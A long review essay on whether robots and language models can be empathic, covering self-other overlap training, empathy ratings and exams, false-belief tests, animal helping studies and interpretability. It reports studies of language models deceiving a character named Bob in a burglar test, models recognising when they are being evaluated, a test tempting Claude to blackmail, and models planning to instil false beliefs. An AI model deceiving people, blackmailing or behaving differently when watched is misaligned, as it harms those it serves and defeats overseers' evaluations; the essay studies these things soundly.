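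In the test, the model plays a character who wants to steal the same valuable object as Bob, and only that character knows which of two rooms it is in. Bob asks which room, and the researchers counted the model's answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. They trained each of three language models five times and tested each trained version on 250 examples. They also tested the models on two situations that were not in the training data, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

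| Test | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Treasure hunt, after | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape room, before | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Escape room, after | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

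Scores on a general test of ability fell slightly for the two larger models and stayed about the same for Mistral. Training had a large effect on the burglar test, but the rate before training seems to depend on details of the set-up. A conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a rate of 95.2 per cent before training and 15.9 per cent after it for the same Mistral model.

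It is less clear that the models became honest. A thief choosing a room for himself will name the one with the valuable object. If training makes the prompt about Bob look like the prompt about the model, the easiest thing for the model to learn may be to name the valuable object's room whoever is asking. A test in which Bob wanted the plastic fork would help distinguish this from honesty. Carauleanu and colleagues print two answers from a trained model, and both are odd. In one, the model correctly sends Bob to the dining room, which has an espresso machine, but then explains that the fork in the bedroom is "a decoy to mislead others".

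There is also some doubt about whether overlap caused the change. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but overlap did not change in the layers where the researchers had measured it for the other models. They then measured different layers and found that overlap had increased there.

The same paper's experiment with two simulated agents, one blue and one red, has an even simpler explanation. Only the blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the real goal, so the red one follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark, where it was trapped. After they added overlap training, the blue agent began to behave much like one trained without any incentive to deceive.

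The "self" input was what the blue agent observes when the red agent is out of range, and the "other" input was the same observation with the red agent within range. Training the network to treat the two inputs alike teaches it to respond as if the red agent were not there, and an agent that ignores its follower will drive straight to the goal. This would also explain why overlap distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones with at least 94 per cent accuracy, since a deceiver has to keep track of its victim. The blue agent stopped doing harm, but it may have done so by paying less attention to the red agent than an object model would.

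Overlap between representations of self and other can apparently arise without special training. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad, with loss of energy standing in for distress. When a network was a suitable size and the two characters depended on each other, it came to use some of the same units for a character's own distress and for the other's. Wyrick argues that a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately instead of sharing units. However, the networks learned from examples that included the right move, so the shared units did not have to motivate helping.

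Ordinary learning may also undo overlap that designers add. If an agent treats a friend's biscuit as its own, it will predict a reward when the friend eats it, receive nothing, and adjust until it can tell the friend's biscuits from its own. Designers could continue the overlap training, but it would work against the agent's other learning.

### Which self?

These methods also assume that the machine has a stable model of itself to reuse. A robot's battery reading is a reasonable candidate, but a language model's "self" is much harder to identify. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models' instructions gave them either their true identity or that of a rival company's model. Their self-preference depended partly on which identity they were given. If instructions can change what a model treats as itself, they might also undo any overlap between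 its model of itself and its model of a person.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines whether such models can learn to predict their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. After training, one model's predictions partly described its earlier behaviour. On another test, some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from the model behaving more like other models, which made it easier to predict without specific knowledge of it. A robot that ran on such a model might have little accurate self-knowledge to use in understanding others.

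### When other people are not like the robot

If the linen robot had an accurate self-model and imagined itself in the place of the man in bed four, it would rate his position as one of the most comfortable on the ward, because lying still keeps its own motors cool and uses hardly any charge. It would conclude that a woman doing painful exercises after knee surgery needed to be rescued from overheating. More practice at changing places would not correct these mistakes, because the robot would still be judging other people's situations by its own values.

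Bussmann and colleagues recognise the problem, pointing out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall, whereas a cat does not, and that two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious. They expect the method to work best for harms that most bodies share, such as a fall or a crushing blow, and suggest that other agents could signal when the robot has got something wrong. This would help less when the one affected stays quiet, as a patient might.

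*EMOTE* (2023) describes a learner that translates another agent's situation into its own terms. In one simulated world, each agent has its own food pellets. When taking the other agent's perspective, the learner came to treat that agent's pellets as equivalent to its own, and its own pellets as bare floor. The method therefore doesn't assume that both agents want the same things, but it still assumes that they pursue what they want in the same way. In another world, the learner sometimes mistook a button for the other agent's food because the button stood in front of the door the agent was heading for.

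Likeness can even determine whether a robot recognises someone as an agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, had a program watch a grid in which one figure walked purposefully to a corner and another wandered at random. The program's model of how agents behave came from what a different agent had learned while collecting food. It learned to imitate the purposeful figure and disregarded the wanderer. By that standard, the randomly moving cat in Bussmann's experiment would probably not have counted as an agent, and a confused patient who paces the corridor might not either. Kuhn and colleagues have not yet tested the method when the observer and the observed differ greatly. The expanding self that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe has the same limit, because it would take in "similarly embodied" agents, and few people on a ward have bodies like a robot's.

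Overlap training also risks removing the distinction between self and other, which empathy needs. If the linen robot's internal activity were identical for "I am in distress" and "he is in distress", the robot would be back at emotional contagion, where Asada's sequence starts. Asada expects a robot to reach concern by learning to separate itself from others, and Zeng's group gave its agent special cells for that purpose.

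Carauleanu and colleagues want only partial overlap, and they checked for this danger. They described a game show in which the model and Bob had each seen the same kind of object in a different room, and asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time after training. The accuracy of CalmeRys, which had become the least deceptive of the three, fell from 100 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers propose adding a training term that penalises any loss of ability, as they did for the blue agent. But correct answers to a single question about a room are weak evidence that a model can still distinguish its own wishes and fears from Bob's.

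Lim and Okuno's robot doesn't have to be as similar to people as the others do. It only has to learn that a certain tone of voice goes with something being wrong, whether the problem is a low battery or a feared operation. It would still have to find out from the man what was wrong, and a caregiver could correct it when it guessed badly. If a nurse told it off for bringing him a charging cable, it might begin to learn that his distress and its own need different remedies.

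## What do the existing tests of machine empathy measure?

Researchers have tested machine empathy by asking people what they thought of a machine, giving it an exam about emotions, and watching what it did when someone needed help. The same machine can do very well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a hospital choosing the more empathic of two linen robots might choose differently depending on the test it used.

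### Asking people

Most tests of social robots rely on people's opinions. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), user studies commonly use standard questionnaires about matters such as trust and ease of use, and competitions between social robots have also depended mainly on human assessment.

Some questionnaires deal directly with empathy. In the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which Matthias Schmidmaier and colleagues published in 2024, people rate ten statements about a system, including that it understood their needs, that it showed interest in them and that they trusted it. A high score is evidence only that people perceive the system as empathetic. The con artist who posed as a bank's security officer would also have scored high with his victim before she discovered the fraud.

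In 2014 Iolanda Leite and colleagues reported one of the longer studies of an empathic robot. Sixteen children at a school played chess once a week for five weeks with iCat, a desktop robot with a cat's face. The robot estimated how each child was feeling and offered encouragement. Lim and Yalçin cite the study as evidence that such behaviour can make children feel more engaged and better supported. The children's ratings stayed about as high in the last week as in the first, so they were probably not just responding to the robot's novelty. But the ratings don't show whether the robot judged the children's moods correctly, because a child can feel supported even when it guesses wrong.

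People may even rate a robot as more empathic when it has misread someone. In 2010 Henriette Cramer and colleagues showed 133 people videos of the iCat robot with an actor. Viewers trusted the robot less when its response did not fit the actor's mood. Yet when the actor's situation was bad, they rated the robot's empathic abilities higher if it responded as though things were going well. Perhaps they took its cheerfulness for encouragement.

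### Sympathy written by a machine

Many recent rating studies use written replies instead of robots. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 people, who read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with one reply by a person and one by a version of GPT-4. Participants judged whether each reply reflected the narrator's emotional state, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal, and the researchers combined these answers into a compassion score from 1 to 5.

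| Experiment | Readers | Who wrote the human replies | GPT-4's lead when readers did not know the author | GPT-4's lead when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Members of the public, selected for writing compassionate replies | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | 197 | The same people | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Trained crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Trained crisis-line volunteers | – | 0.50 |

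The model's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the fourth experiment, readers also rated its replies as more understanding, validating and caring.

These results are good evidence that readers find the model's prose compassionate, but weaker evidence about people's empathy, because only ten people wrote the human replies, five in each group. Crisis-line volunteers normally work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask follow-up questions. The readers also judged replies to other people's troubles, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that people seeking comfort for themselves might respond differently.

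Studies of medical advice have similar problems. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from an online forum and had clinicians rate a doctor's answer and ChatGPT's answer to each. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the clinicians rated 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic but only 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors' answers were much shorter, which left less room for sympathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a review of 15 such comparisons. Pooled results from 13 favoured AI, but most of the studies used only text, and many relied on unvalidated measures or on raters standing in for patients.

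*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that these ratings depend on more than the reply. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies that an AI had written. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, and those participants rated it as more empathic and supportive. It also gave them more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human author had used AI.

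The machine had done the same thing in both cases, so the difference in ratings reflects what people believed about who wrote the replies, not a difference in the machine's empathy. It may be reasonable for that belief to affect the ratings, since a reply from a person is evidence that someone cared enough to write it. But a hospital that compared a robot's ratings with a nurse's would be measuring patients' beliefs about robots and nurses as well as what the two did.

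People's choices can also conflict with their ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes studies in which participants imagined being in a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and chose whether a person or an AI would reply. In the first study, 152 people chose the human reply 57.1 per cent of the time, but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

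They also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, even though they knew which replies came from a machine. Perry had argued that human empathy matters partly because it takes effort to give, but these participants presumably judged effort by the text of the replies.

In a later study, the AI's lead was much smaller, at about 0.2 points, and people chose the human reply 62.1 per cent of the time. That study used the human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, which the earlier team had selected for quality or obtained from crisis volunteers. It also used different situations, half of them happy, so better writers may not explain the whole change. Still, a claim that AI is "more empathic than humans" depends heavily on which humans wrote the replies.

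### Faces, voices and hidden operators

A robot's face, voice and body also affect how people rate it. Lim and Yalçin describe M-Path, an animated character that listens and responds in real time. People saw affective empathy in its facial expressions alone, and adding words made no significant difference. Lim and Yalçin also describe MAX, a character that plays games. People found it odd when MAX cheered because they had beaten it, but a version that showed no emotion irritated them most.

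A designer can therefore raise a robot's score by making its eyebrows more expressive. To find out whether the robot's understanding affects the score, researchers need to compare it with a robot that has the same face and voice but responds at the wrong moments.

Some tests of robot empathy partly measure the understanding of a hidden human operator. In a *Wizard of Oz* study, the operator controls some or all of what a robot says and does while participants believe that it is acting by itself. In 2012, Laurel Riek reviewed 54 papers that used the method and found that operators most often handled language. The method is a sensible way to test a design for a robot before anyone can build it. But if the operator notices that a patient's voice has become unsteady and selects a comforting phrase, the patient's rating of the robot is partly a rating of the operator. Scripts cause a similar problem,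 because the scriptwriter already knows what will upset the person.

Short encounters make both problems worse. A patient who meets the linen robot for ten minutes may enjoy its attention and never discover that it asks everyone the same question, though she might have noticed by the third night.

### Exams about emotions

Some tests avoid relying on opinions by using questions that have right answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five exams that psychologists had written for people. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In other items, the model must choose the best way to handle an emotion. For example, a colleague who has lost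 his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting, and the options range from cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee to telling him the meeting is too important to miss.

Each model took each exam ten times. On average, the models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies. Many of those people were students, so the comparison is not with counsellors or nurses.

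The models may have seen some of the questions before, because the full lists of questions for several of the tests are online. Researchers call this *contamination*, and a contaminated test may measure memory.

Schlegel and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the exams, and it produced 105 scenarios. People who compared these with the originals found 12 per cent highly similar to at least one of them. Another 467 people took both an original exam and its new version, and the two were about equally difficult. A model that had merely memorised the answers could not easily have written the new versions. However, the researchers had given ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the questions it missed, and had revised their instructions until the new items had the right form.

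*EmoBench*, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, found other weaknesses in earlier tests for language models. Most measured only whether a model could identify which emotion someone was feeling, and drew largely on existing collections of text, which contained common patterns and labelling errors.

Even a new exam needs someone to decide which answers are correct. The psychologists behind these exams relied on expert judgement or theories of emotion and conflict, but people differ in the help they want. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 1,800 scenes, each with five reasonable actions a robot could take. The participants often preferred different actions, and on average each accepted 2.24 of the five. Every model tested predicted a person's choices better when it had information about that person, such as their personality and trust in robots. The size of the improvement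 is hard to judge because the researchers reported results from whichever profile setting worked best for each combination of person and model.

*RobotEQ 3.0* also measures empathy, but in its human participants. Predicting that a frightened man would like company is at most cognitive empathy.

A high score on an emotion exam similarly shows only that a model knows how people generally feel in situations described in words, and what experts would advise. The exam question includes the fact that the colleague is crying, but the linen robot would have to notice this while carrying sheets, without anyone asking it a question. Research on psychopathy suggests that this difference matters, because some people seem able to identify a feeling when asked but often fail to respond to it otherwise.

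### False-belief stories

Researchers have also given language models written versions of the false-belief task. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate.

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories, for example by making the bag transparent so that the woman could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* explains that GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed to recognise that the change had removed the false belief. It had apparently learned how stories about wrongly labelled bags usually end.

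Michal Kosinski tried to prevent memorisation in a study published in 2024, for which a research assistant wrote 40 new tasks. Each task had several versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right. GPT-4, the best model then available, solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which was strong evidence against simple memorisation.

Later models do better. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task in which someone puts an object in a blue container and another person moves it to a red one. The models estimated how likely the first person was to look in each container. People often find it hard to ignore what they know about where the object really is. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100 per cent in every condition, whether or not the prompt said where the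 object had gone. The older GPT-4o gave it 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others.

GPT-5's answers are correct, but not much like a person's. Someone who has known a few forgetful people would allow some chance that the owner looks in the wrong place for no good reason.

Predicting a belief is also easier than causing one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to make someone believe something. The differences it reports between models imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 47 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a third. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. Developers have since released stronger versions of all these models.

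This skill is useful for a robot, but it is also dangerous. A nurse can use it to help a confused patient realise that his wife has arrived, but a con artist can use it to make someone believe something false, and neither score would distinguish between the two uses.

### Watching what an animal or a machine does

A test of helping comes closer to measuring concern, because the helper has to do something about the other's trouble. In the best-known example, from 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one of each pair in a narrow tube in an arena. The other rat was free and could open the tube from outside, but nobody had taught it how. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to open the tube. When the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did.

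In another test, a second tube in the arena held five chocolate chips. The free rats could have eaten all the chocolate before releasing their companion, but they opened both tubes and left the companion about one and a half chips on average.

Critics suggested that the free rats opened the door because they wanted company. Bartal and colleagues had tested this by having the trapped rat escape into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening the door. But these rats might have been continuing a habit they formed when a companion did join them. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues started some rats with the separate space, so opening the door had never brought them company. These rats showed little sign of learning to release their partners, which suggests that the desire for contact motivates rats to open the door.

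Other results support Bartal. In 2016 her group gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly did not open one to free a trapped companion, so some emotional arousal seems to matter for helping. In 2020 Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would release a partner from a pool of water even when the two could not meet afterwards.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a companion's distress affects a rat and can move it to act. They do not show whether the rat wants the companion to feel better or wants its own agitation to stop. Opening a door is weak evidence of understanding. In 2018 Laleh Quinn and colleagues reported that rats also released small robots from a tube, especially one that had behaved sociably towards them.

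In simulated tests, the motive is less in doubt because the researchers build it in. Rescues by the agents that Zeng's group and Yoshida and Man built show that the link between the other agent's state and the helper's own works in the test world. They don't show whether the agents would recognise unfamiliar kinds of trouble.

A helping test for a real robot would need controls like those in the rat experiments. If the linen robot fetches a nurse for a man who is calling out, the hospital should check whether it also fetches one when a television character calls out, or when the man is calling to a friend. If it does, the robot may have learned only to respond to loud voices.

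### Would putting a language model in a robot settle the matter?

Language models know a lot about emotions and can write compassionate replies. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a good language model is enough to make a robot empathic. It puts language models that can interpret images in charge of a simulated household robot, which can speak, move around, knock on doors and carry things. The simulated residents react to what the robot does. The test has 750 scored episodes in six simulated weeks and covers 15 social skills, including emotional support and theory of mind.

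Some episodes test helping in a way that a written exam cannot. In one, a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine. A small child thinks it is juice and asks for some. A robot that politely refuses but leaves the cup within the child's reach still fails, because it has to move the cup to pass.

The newest models passed most of the episodes, with GPT-6 Astra at 83.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 82.0 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues also reversed some household rules to test whether models were relying on prior knowledge, for instance by having the robot serve children before their elders. Of 57 cases that models had passed under the original rules, they passed 56 under the reversed ones. They handled these changes much better than GPT-3.5 handled the transparent bag, but they were given the new rules in writing and did not have to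 infer anyone's belief.

In the week with an older couple called Margaret and Arthur, GPT-4o worked out a suitable response in 61.3 per cent of episodes but passed only 27.3 per cent. One reason was that it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. Margaret would not have heard these replies, even if they seemed sympathetic to someone reading the transcript.

The software around a model can matter almost as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2 per cent of episodes in the three household weeks with only a minimal connection to the robot. Better descriptions of the robot's commands raised the same model's pass rate to 67.0 per cent, a searchable memory raised it to 77.4, and better instructions and labelled faces raised it to 79.5.

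Theory of mind remained difficult. The best models from six developers passed 87.4 per cent of the episodes that required them to remember facts about a person, but only 66.1 per cent of those that required them to keep track of what people knew, believed or felt. Individual models' scores on the second group ranged from 26.7 to 86.7 per cent. In one kind of episode, a woman has told only the robot that she is ill and resting, and her housemate asks whether she is angry with him. The robot has to remember what she said and recognise that he was never told. His lack of knowledge is much harder to spot in the middle of a conversation than in a story that ends by asking where Sally will look.

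*LUDIUS* comes close to a shared benchmark for embodied empathy, which the field has lacked. Kim and colleagues compared it with 14 other tests of robots and simulated agents. Only three cover emotional support, and they use recorded interactions or questions about what a robot ought to do. In *LUDIUS*, a model acts and people respond, at least in simulation. But the two companies that sponsored the test, LUDO robotics and the games firm KRAFTON, also trained a model for the task. Other groups have not yet had time to adopt the test or find its faults.

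It is also a test of social intelligence, which is broader than empathy in some ways and narrower in others. Another language model grades emotional support by rating the robot's replies from 1 to 7, and 5 is a pass. The score therefore measures empathy as perceived by a machine. In a sample of the other items it graded, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters about 90 per cent of the time, but this shows only that it grades replies roughly as people do.

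The simulation also removes much of what makes a real ward difficult. The robot receives the speaker's identity, labels for the faces it recognises and a correct record of the week so far, even if the robot made mistakes on Monday. Its prompt instructs it to be a considerate member of the household. The scoring doesn't measure whether a resident's distress changes a lasting state in the robot, or what the robot would do if the prompt gave it a different aim.

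A language model therefore gives a robot a great deal of knowledge about people and the ability to talk to them well. It does not by itself give the robot reliable senses, a dependable link between words and movements, or concern for the person in front of it.

### Is simulated empathy a deception?

Tests that reward convincing sympathy also raise a moral question. Lim and Yalçin note that people often regard feigned emotion as manipulative, and that Turkle strongly opposes machines that feign it. In her 2011 book *Alone Together*, Turkle describes a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. The woman stroked Paro, a robot seal, told it that it was sad too, and comforted it, which seemed to comfort her. Turkle was troubled because the seal understood nothing of what the woman told it. She argues that eye contact and responsive movements trigger feelings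 that people evolved to have towards living things, and that people may come to expect less from one another as a result.

Some researchers reply that the important question is how the recipient feels. On this view, which Wenger and colleagues describe, it is unhelpful to separate "fake" from "true" empathy if someone feels cared for and comforted. An AI is also available at any hour and does not tire of listening. This is a good reason to study what helps people, but it does not show that there is no deception, since a con artist's victim can also feel cared for throughout the call.

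A better reply is that the comfort may not depend on a false belief. In Ovsyannikova's fourth experiment, every reader knew which responses came from an AI, and they still rated those responses as more compassionate. An informed adult can find a machine's words helpful, as she might a novel, without believing that anyone is suffering alongside her. This argument is much weaker for a small child, or for a person with dementia, who may not understand or remember that the words come from a machine. It is also weaker for a robot than for text, because a sad face and a trembling voice still affect people who have been told that they come from a machine.

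Tagesson and Stenseke point out that people's attitudes to AI can change. They cite a 2023 study in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues led people to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. People who expected a caring AI rated it as more empathic and trustworthy. This supports Tagesson and Stenseke's point, but it also strengthens Turkle's case, since it suggests that a company can make its product seem kinder by saying that the product cares.

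People pretend too, as when a nurse hides her fear or a tired doctor sounds warmer than she feels. This isn't usually called fraud, partly because both are trying to help the patient. A robot's display of empathy resembles good bedside manner if its designers are also trying to help, or a con artist's phone call if they want to keep the patient on a paid service for longer. In both cases, any intention to deceive belongs to the designers, not to today's robots.

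Much of the problem disappears if a machine does not claim feelings that nobody has reason to think it has. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that a system can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician who feels. Rubin's experiments suggest that leaving out such claims would do little harm, because the "AI" label most damaged replies that emphasised sharing an emotion or caring. The linen robot could acknowledge the distress of the man in bed four without saying that it is frightened for him. It could tell him that it has noticed him reading his consent form for the third time, and ask whether he would like a nurse to go through it with him.

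## Could any test tell empathy from an imitation of it?

If the linen robot offers to fetch a nurse without claiming to be frightened, it deceives nobody, but the man in bed four still doesn't know what is happening inside it. He might wonder whether the robot represents his fear, whether that changes a state of its own, and whether the change makes it help. He might also wonder whether it feels anything. Engineers could answer all the questions about the robot's organisation and still leave the one about feeling open, since someone who holds the experiential view of empathy can agree with a functionalist about every circuit in the robot and still not know whether it feels anything.

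### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces of food, but a barrier hid one of them from its rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, as if it knew what the rival could see.

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues object that such an animal may know only how rivals behave. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out their argument, known as the *logical problem*. A chimpanzee that reads minds has to know that a situation puts its rival in a mental state and that this state leads to an action:

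rival faces the food → rival sees the food → rival takes the food

An animal that knows a rival facing food can see it, and that a rival that sees food will take it, also knows that a rival facing food will take it. This shorter rule makes the same prediction without the step about seeing. No animal is telepathic, so every judgement about a mind has to start from something observable, and a sceptic can always write a rule that goes straight from that observation to the action. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk concluded that experiments of this kind could not "add a single bit of evidence" specifically for reasoning about mental states. The same objection applies to the linen robot, because "patients who keep rereading their consent forms want a nurse" gives the same prediction about the man in bed four as "frightened patients want a nurse".

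The shorter rule also looks simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* explains that the philosopher Elliott Sober attributes this simplicity to the step that the behaviour-reading hypothesis leaves out.

That advantage disappears when many signs lead to many responses. Suppose the robot can detect six signs of fear and has four ways of responding. Connecting every sign directly to every response takes 24 rules. If all six signs instead set a single entry, "afraid", and all four responses depend on that entry, ten links are enough.

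The psychologist Andrew Whiten treats a shared entry of this kind as the mark of a mind reader. Researchers can also test for one. Suppose a nurse teaches the robot that a patient whistles when he is afraid, and the robot learns to dim the lights for him. If the robot has a shared entry, it should immediately use its other three responses too, whereas with separate rules it would have to learn each one.

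Halina replies that the logical problem applies to all of science. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that any theory that uses something unobservable to connect observable events can be rewritten to connect them directly. Physicists could remove electrons from their theories this way, but few would want to. Halina accepts that no single experiment can rule out a behaviour rule, but argues that a varied collection of experiments can count against one. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see something when the person faces away from it, closes their eyes or stands behind an opaque barrier. If these situations share nothing observable, the best explanation is that chimpanzees group them by what the person can see.

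The history of the research supports Halina's claim that evidence can change minds on this question. In 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees mostly ignored whether a person could see them begging. But the animals had needed hundreds of trials to learn to choose between two people, a choice they don't normally face. When later researchers presented one person at a time, chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether that person could see.

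The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks one observable feature, a direct line of gaze, might still explain many of these results. His proposed experiments therefore separate the object an animal faces from how that object looks to it. American Scientist describes one that uses real yellow bananas, fake orange ones and a red screen that makes the yellow ones look orange. A chimpanzee that understood appearances should expect a rival behind the screen to mistake a real banana for a fake, while one that went only by line of gaze should expect the rival to take it.

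Engineers can test a machine more directly than researchers can test a chimpanzee. They can read Leonardo's record of where a man thinks the chips are, whereas researchers can't read a chimpanzee's record of what a rival sees. Engineers can also change Leonardo's record and see whether the robot's help changes. The remaining dispute would be about whether the record should be called a "belief", since everyone could see how it affects the robot's behavior.

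### The gaming problem

The logical problem is whether a robot understands somebody else. Another problem is that people sometimes treat a machine's behaviour as evidence of its own feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine believed it, but Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security policies.

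The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay for the magazine Aeon, reprinted in YFile (2023). They start with how scientists look for pain in animals. An animal may nurse a wound, give up something valuable to avoid a severe shock, or come to prefer a place where it received a painkiller. Each of these markers is evidence of pain, though none is conclusive. The *gaming problem* is that a system trained on human behaviour can show such markers without having the mental state or intending to deceive anyone. LaMDA learned to continue text as a person would, and people often write about fearing death.

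An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that crabs feel pain. If they do, she expects 80 per cent of them to tend their wounds, and if they don't, 10 per cent. When she sees a crab tending a wound, her estimate should rise to 67 per cent. Suppose she also gives LaMDA a 20 per cent chance of having feelings, and expects it to write about fear 90 per cent of the time whether it has them or not. Reading its plea should leave her estimate at 20 per cent.

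Bodily behaviour can also be gamed. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps doctors learn how hard to press. The robot registers pressure and produces a facial expression modelled on a person in pain. A pained face is good evidence of pain in people, but this robot would make one whether or not it felt any.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that nobody studying a mouse has to ask whether it knows what people find persuasive and has decided to use that knowledge. But a language model's training text may contain everything it needs to be persuasive. Empathy is especially easy to imitate because that text is full of people consoling one another, readers' opinions of who did it well, and descriptions of the tests that researchers use.

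Tests adapted from animal research face the same difficulty. Scientific American reports on a study, co-written by Birch, that was based on an experiment in which hermit crabs abandoned their shells if an electric shock was strong enough. The researchers had language models play a text game in which they could win points and avoid pain that was described to them. A model that gives up points to avoid severe pain does what people in its training text would do, so the choice could be imitation. Birch says that no comprehensive test for sentience in AI exists.

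Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of both, and the best of them told the two apart well above chance, though less well than people did. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test that tempts a model to blackmail somebody. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail anyone. A kind response in a test of empathy may likewise show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

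### What looking inside can add

Andrews and Birch conclude that researchers should look beneath behaviour for features that a system cannot game. When the feature is the system's organisation, this means finding out which internal parts produce the helping. The food-sharing experiments by Yoshida and Man are a useful small example because they separate the effect of coupling an agent's internal state to its partner's from the effect of only observing the partner's state.

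The coupled Possessor that could not see its Partner's energy passed food often. This was evidence of coupling, because passing never improved its own energy. The coupled Possessor that could see its Partner's energy timed its passes better, which shows that it also used knowledge of the Partner.

Measuring timing takes some care. Yoshida and Man counted how often each Possessor passed food to a hungry Partner. The coupled Possessor that could not see did no better on this count than those without coupling, probably because a Partner that receives so much food is seldom hungry. A fairer measure compares rates:

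timing = P(help when needed) − P(help when not needed)

A helper that passes food on 90 per cent of the steps when its Partner is hungry and 10 per cent of the others has a timing score of 0.8. A helper that passes food on 70 per cent of steps regardless of need scores 0, even though it will feed a hungry Partner about 14 times if the Partner is hungry on 20 steps out of 1,000. A helper that never passes food also scores 0, so researchers need to know both how often an agent helps and when.

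These comparisons show which design produces helping, but not what keeps a trained agent helping. Yoshida and Man trained separate Possessors for each condition, and the coupling affected them through the reward. The network that chose their actions received the Possessor's own energy and sometimes the Partner's, but not the combined drive. A fully trained Possessor would presumably keep passing food, as it had learned to do, if its coupling were set to zero and its learning turned off. Sanyal's agent, by contrast, stopped helping without its coupling, because its planner relied directly on the state that the partner's distress disturbed.

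Language models are harder to examine because nobody wrote their internal variables. To look for representations of emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. With lists of only two numbers, an average of (5, 2) for fear and an overall average of (3, 2) would give a difference of (2, 0). Each difference is an *emotion vector*, which the researchers can look for in the network's activity as it processes other text, or add to that activity to see what changes.

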